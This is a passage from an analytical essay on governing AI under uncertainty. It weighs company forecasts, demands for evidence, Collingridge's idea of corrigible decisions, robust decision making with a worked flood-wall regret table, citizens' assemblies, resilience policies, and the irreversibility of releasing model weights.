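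If the estimate is right, the delay barely changes the industry's direction. Anthropic also chose how long to wait and on what conditions, just as OpenAI's perplexity proposal would have companies agree on their own limits. Both examples fit the worry of Garibay-Petersen and colleagues that urgency leaves decisions with the companies. But without the forecast's figure of 2 to 3 days, outsiders could easily have assumed that a six-week delay added six weeks of safety.

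AI companies' mixed motives are a good reason to want such outside estimates. The companies tell investors that AI will soon be extremely powerful and tell governments that it may be extremely dangerous, and they profit if investors believe them. The AI Now Institute points to a reported agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. A company's forecast is weaker evidence than the same forecast from someone who gains nothing by it, though it may still be correct.

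Whether the companies gain from a warning about danger depends on the policy that follows. Andreessen and the institute agree about little else, but both suspect that large companies could use talk of risk to win protection from competitors. A licence costing $10 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion, but half the revenue of one earning $20 million. Large companies might welcome that rule, but the same forecast could also justify the halt that Public Citizen wants, from which they would have much more to lose.

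### Demanding evidence first

People who distrust forecasts often say that governments should wait for solid evidence of harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that this demand can also protect existing interests. They consider evidence essential but object to setting the standard so high that governments neglect some risks altogether. They cite the precedents of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when calls for stronger evidence helped industries delay regulation.

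A high standard of proof is easier to meet for harms that happen often. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, doctors can record hundreds of cases, and regulators can act on them. A loss of control over AI might happen only once, and the evidence would come too late. Companies also hold much of the evidence. A regulator may ask for proof that a model can help someone make a weapon, but outsiders can't run thorough tests unless the company gives them access. The company benefits from the lack of proof and can prolong it by refusing access.

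This resembles Sarewitz and Pielke's complaint about research that takes the place of a decision. They criticised politicians who wait for better predictions, and Casper and colleagues criticise those who wait for better records of harm. In both cases, existing policy continues. The argument also challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people proposing costly restrictions should carry the burden of proof. If the companies control the evidence, that rule favours them regardless of how dangerous AI is.

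Casper and colleagues propose that governments begin with rules that produce evidence. Their 15 goals include requiring companies to register models and report incidents, letting independent assessors examine the systems, and protecting employees who reveal dangers. Such rules restrict companies much less than a halt would, and a government could justify them without estimating the probability of extinction.

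The historical cases are one-sided, since the people who warned about tobacco and fossil fuels turned out to be right. A list of exaggerated alarms would make waiting for evidence look wiser. The cases show that a demand for proof can serve an industry, but not that every such demand does. Gathering evidence can also become a reason for delay, as the ten-year programme on acid rain was for much of the 1980s. If a law required companies to report incidents but didn't say what number or kind would lead to restrictions, it could leave them free to build whatever they liked while reports accumulated.

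## What the critics would use instead of forecasts

A law that makes companies report AI incidents helps only if somebody can still act on the reports. David Collingridge applied much the same test to every decision about technology. His dilemma is that people understand a technology's effects only once it is hard to change. He thought better prediction would not solve this, so he looked for ways to keep technologies easy to change. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that scholars often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with his proposals.

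### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge called a decision "highly corrigible" if people would discover a mistake quickly and could undo it cheaply. He therefore preferred many small units to a few large ones, and low fixed costs to high ones. He distrusted projects that took years to build and needed a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

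He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners overestimate demand to be safe and build large power stations. Customers then use more electricity because there is plenty of it, so the forecast comes true, and saving energy never looks worth the risk.

Suppose a utility can build one large station for $5 billion or ten small ones for $600 million each. If demand grows as expected, the small stations cost $1 billion more in total. If demand stalls after the utility has built three, it has spent only $1.8 billion. With *p* as the chance of a stall, the small stations have the lower expected cost when:

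6 − 4.2*p* < 5, so *p* > 24 per cent

The philosopher Marvin Croy objected to Collingridge on these grounds in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). He points out that flexibility costs money and that somebody has to decide how much of it to buy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee what cars would do to the air, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Collingridge answered that people can judge how flexible a system is without knowing what will happen around it. On that basis, the utility could judge that small stations are more flexible, but not whether the flexibility is worth an extra $1 billion. Croy's more modest advice is that developers should always include some easily corrected options among those they pursue, which doesn't require such accurate predictions.

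### Policies that do tolerably well in many futures

When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, analysts at RAND were already arguing about computer simulations of combat. While the British fleet was still at sea, the sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models provided insight rather than predictions. Robert Lempert and others at RAND later developed a method for using models in that way, called robust decision making. Lempert (2025) writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the method aims to improve decisions rather than predictions.

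Participants first agree on their goals, the policies they might adopt and what they are unsure about. Analysts then run each policy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) calls this step "scenario discovery", because the sets of futures in which a policy misses its goals become the scenarios that people discuss. Finally, everyone compares the policies and tries to improve them, often by adding a warning sign to watch for and a planned response.

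Analysts often compare policies by their regret, the difference between what a policy costs in a given future and what the best policy for that future would have cost. The table applies this to a river town. Each cell gives the total cost of construction and flood damage in millions of dollars, with regret in brackets.

| Policy | Floods stay the same | Somewhat worse | Much worse | Largest regret |
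|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the old wall | 10 (0) | 50 (10) | 150 (90) | 90 |
| Build a wall that the town can raise later | 25 (15) | 40 (0) | 80 (20) | 20 |
| Build a high wall now | 60 (50) | 60 (20) | 60 (0) | 50 |

A council that wants to minimize its largest regret will build the adaptable wall, while one that cares only about the highest possible cost will build the high wall, which never costs more than $60 million. Robust decision making doesn't prescribe either rule. Its users often look for a policy whose regret stays below some limit in most futures, and they have to choose the limit.

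The table also shows that even a perfect flood forecast could save the town at most $20 million once the adaptable wall is an option. This supports *Do we need better predictions to adapt to a changing climate?* (2009), in which Dessai, Hulme and colleagues, including Lempert and Pielke, argued that societies can and must adapt without accurate and precise climate predictions.

Dessai and his co-authors were answering scientists who wanted large new investments in climate modelling. *Climate Models are the Answer* (Pielke, 2009) quotes two British researchers who argued that a proposed $100 billion fund for vulnerable countries would be best guided by highly accurate local predictions. A summit of modellers had also called for computers a thousand times more powerful. Dessai and his co-authors thought society would gain more from finding out which decisions are vulnerable to uncertainty.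 They wanted officials to test plans against a wide range of climatic, economic and political futures.

*The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) made the opposite case, arguing that research could reduce much of the uncertainty about regional temperatures over the next few decades, and that this could be very valuable because adaptation is so expensive. Which side is right depends partly on the options. If the town could only repair the old wall or build the high one, even the option with the smaller maximum regret could leave it $50 million worse off than the other, and a good forecast could be worth much more.

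### What happens when people use these methods

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. A computer tool gave some of them scenarios and others forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but those with scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often, largely because they focused more on the worst futures. The experiment measured what people chose, not how well a fishery did afterwards. Focusing more on the worst futures is an improvement only if people would otherwise have given them too little weight.

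There is little experimental evidence on scenario planning more generally. An extensive search in the mid-2010s found only three earlier experiments on whether it affects managers' judgement, all with students. Two looked at confidence and reached opposite conclusions. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* also noted a shortage of research, and warned that even well-made scenarios can fail to affect policy without support from the organisations meant to use them. This is close to what happened in Bangladesh, where the four stories about the delta ended up in an annex.

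London has had more success with a plan for its tidal flood defences, adopted in 2012. Officials monitor the sea level and the condition of the walls, and make decisions earlier or later depending on what they find. In 2023 they brought the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier forward from 2065 to 2050. The plan clearly led officials to change a decision as evidence came in, but nobody can measure how much money this saved or how much damage it prevented, because there is no comparison with what would have happened under an ordinary plan.

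### Choosing the futures is already a forecast

Somebody chose the three futures in the river town's table, and that choice affects which policy has the smallest maximum regret. Without the "much worse" column, it would be repairing the old wall, at $10 million. If the council keeps that column and adds a flood so high that the three policies cost $300 million, $200 million and $100 million, it is the high wall. This would be true even if the chance of such a flood were one in a million, because the calculation ignores probability. A planner who leaves that flood out presumably thinks it is too unlikely to matter, and that judgment is a forecast even if nobody writes it down.

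Users of robust decision making face this problem too. In an early study, David Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology across 1,611 simulated futures. A combination of the two usually did best. But Robalino and Lempert had excluded any future in which new technology spread faster than the fastest rate on record. That limit was reasonable for energy, but in a study of AI it would remove the futures that worry many forecasters most.

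Defenders can accept the objection and reply that the judgements can be rough and that everyone can see and dispute them. Suppose the council thinks there is a one in three chance that floods will get somewhat worse. The adaptable wall then has the lowest expected cost as long as the chance of much worse floods is between about 8 and 55 per cent. Councillors who put that chance at 10 per cent and at 50 per cent can vote for the same wall, and one who puts it at 2 per cent can explain why. Robalino and Lempert similarly mapped which beliefs about the future would favour each policy, instead of settling on one set of probabilities.

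This reply works well for the flood wall but less well for unlikely catastrophes. If an analyst adds human extinction to a table of AI policies and assigns it a large enough loss, a halt to AI development will have the smallest maximum regret, however improbable extinction is. Someone else could add a future in which a pandemic kills everyone because a halt kept AI from finding the cure. To decide whether either future belongs in the table, people have to argue about how likely it is, which is where the specialists and superforecasters got stuck.

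An analyst can also preserve the status quo by leaving a policy out of the comparison. If the town could buy out the lowest houses for $30 million and avoid all further damage, the buy-out's largest regret would be $20 million, and the adaptable wall's would rise to $50 million. Engineers asked only about walls will not find this option. Asking what a policy is for, as Jasanoff does, might lead to it, especially if the people living in those houses can take part.

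### Citizens' assemblies

Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lot so that they roughly match the population. The members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the issue over several days or weekends, and vote on recommendations. Ireland held one on abortion, which Pielke uses as an example of a dispute that science cannot settle. In 2017, 64 per cent of the voting members favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. In a referendum the next year, 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. Public opinion had been changing for years, so the assembly may have revealed the change more than it caused it.

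France's climate convention had less influence than its members expected. Its 150 citizens made 149 proposals in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three, and the government weakened others. The members later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported more encouraging figures in 2020. In about three-quarters of the 55 cases for which it had data, public authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. But authorities that ignore an assembly may be less likely to track its recommendations.

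Britain tried a smaller version on AI in 2019. Two juries of 18 people each spent five days considering whether an AI system should be more accurate or better able to explain its decisions. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as much for recruitment and criminal justice. The data protection regulator, which had helped commission the juries, used the results to prepare its guidance on explaining AI decisions. The organisers assumed that people must give up some accuracy to get explanations, which some computer scientists dispute. They also didn't ask the jurors whether courts should use such systems at all.

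Timing can limit an assembly as much as the question it is given. In early 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected citizens to discuss AI in the European Union, but negotiators had agreed on the main text of the AI Act in December 2023. Genus and Stirling report the same criticism of public engagement in general, which is that officials and companies make the important commitments elsewhere, often earlier. They add that Collingridge wanted to involve people who are usually left out, but never explained how to identify them or give them influence over the decision.

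Companies can organise deliberation too. In 2023 Meta sponsored a forum of more than 1,500 people in four countries on how AI chatbots should behave, which is a narrower question than whether Meta should build them. One safeguard is to let citizens choose the topic. In Belgium's German-speaking community, a permanent council of citizens drawn by lot has chosen topics since 2019, and politicians must respond to the recommendations. Such a council can put a neglected question on the agenda, though its members depend on others for much of their information about it.

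### Resilience to AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that people with very different values and expectations can accept. They recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They sort the measures into four groups. Three contain what they call "no regret" policies, such as protecting the free press, hiring technical experts in government, building early warning systems and protecting whistleblowers. The fourth contains policies, such as encouraging companies to release models openly, that would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

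Some evidence suggests that the first three groups can appeal to people who expect different futures. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right for the opposite reason to theirs. It argues that because AI is *not* normal, it is especially important not to slow down defences while attackers improve.

But "no regret" is too strong. A government that spends $100 million on protecting hospitals from cyberattacks can't spend the same money on screening orders for synthetic DNA. In some futures it will regret that choice, so it needs some idea of which attack is more likely or would do more harm. The fourth group depends even more on a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue that group cautiously for now and be ready to change course, which makes sense only if uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely to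 arrive soon. They describe their view as roughly a median outcome, but give no probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They say that restricting who can obtain powerful AI relies on a single barrier, and that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. In cybersecurity, defenders have long used the same automated tools as attackers to find flaws in software. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers can use a new AI model without waiting for slow organisations to adopt it, and that the US government has done little to build resilience, which requires many agencies to work together.

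Nobody appears to have compared countries that invested in resilience to AI with similar ones that didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor call Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find software flaws with AI before attackers do, important but insufficient. Finding a flaw doesn't make a system safer until someone repairs it, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

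### When people cannot afford to wait

Collingridge's approach works only if people discover a mistake early enough to correct it. The sea rises by a few millimetres a year, so London's planners can watch it and still have decades to build. If the first clear sign of a dangerous AI ability comes six months before the harm, and a new law takes three years, a government that waits for that sign will act too late. The 2026 RAND review's advice to agree on warning signs in advance would shorten the time needed to decide, but not the time needed to hire inspectors or secure a power grid.

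*Radical Optionality*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues for building up government institutions before anyone knows exactly what they will have to do. It assumes, without argument, that there is a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years. This is also a forecast, though a very coarse one. It may be enough to justify hiring a few hundred experts, who would be useful even if transformative AI came later, but not to justify closing an industry.

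Some choices are also much harder to reverse than others. A company that withholds a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can still publish them later, but once they are published, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. Collingridge's test therefore counts against open release, even though Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it as a way to build resilience.

The critics could reply that restrictions are also hard to reverse, since the critics fear a permanent expansion of government power. In their own examples, the United States eventually dropped its restrictions on encryption software, but the surveillance powers that grew in response to attacks with dynamite have lasted. A legislature could reduce the danger by making a restriction expire after two years unless renewed. But even a temporary restriction could do permanent harm if patients died because researchers couldn't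 use the model to develop a treatment. Officials who want to weigh those deaths against the danger of releasing the model need at least a rough idea of how likely each is.
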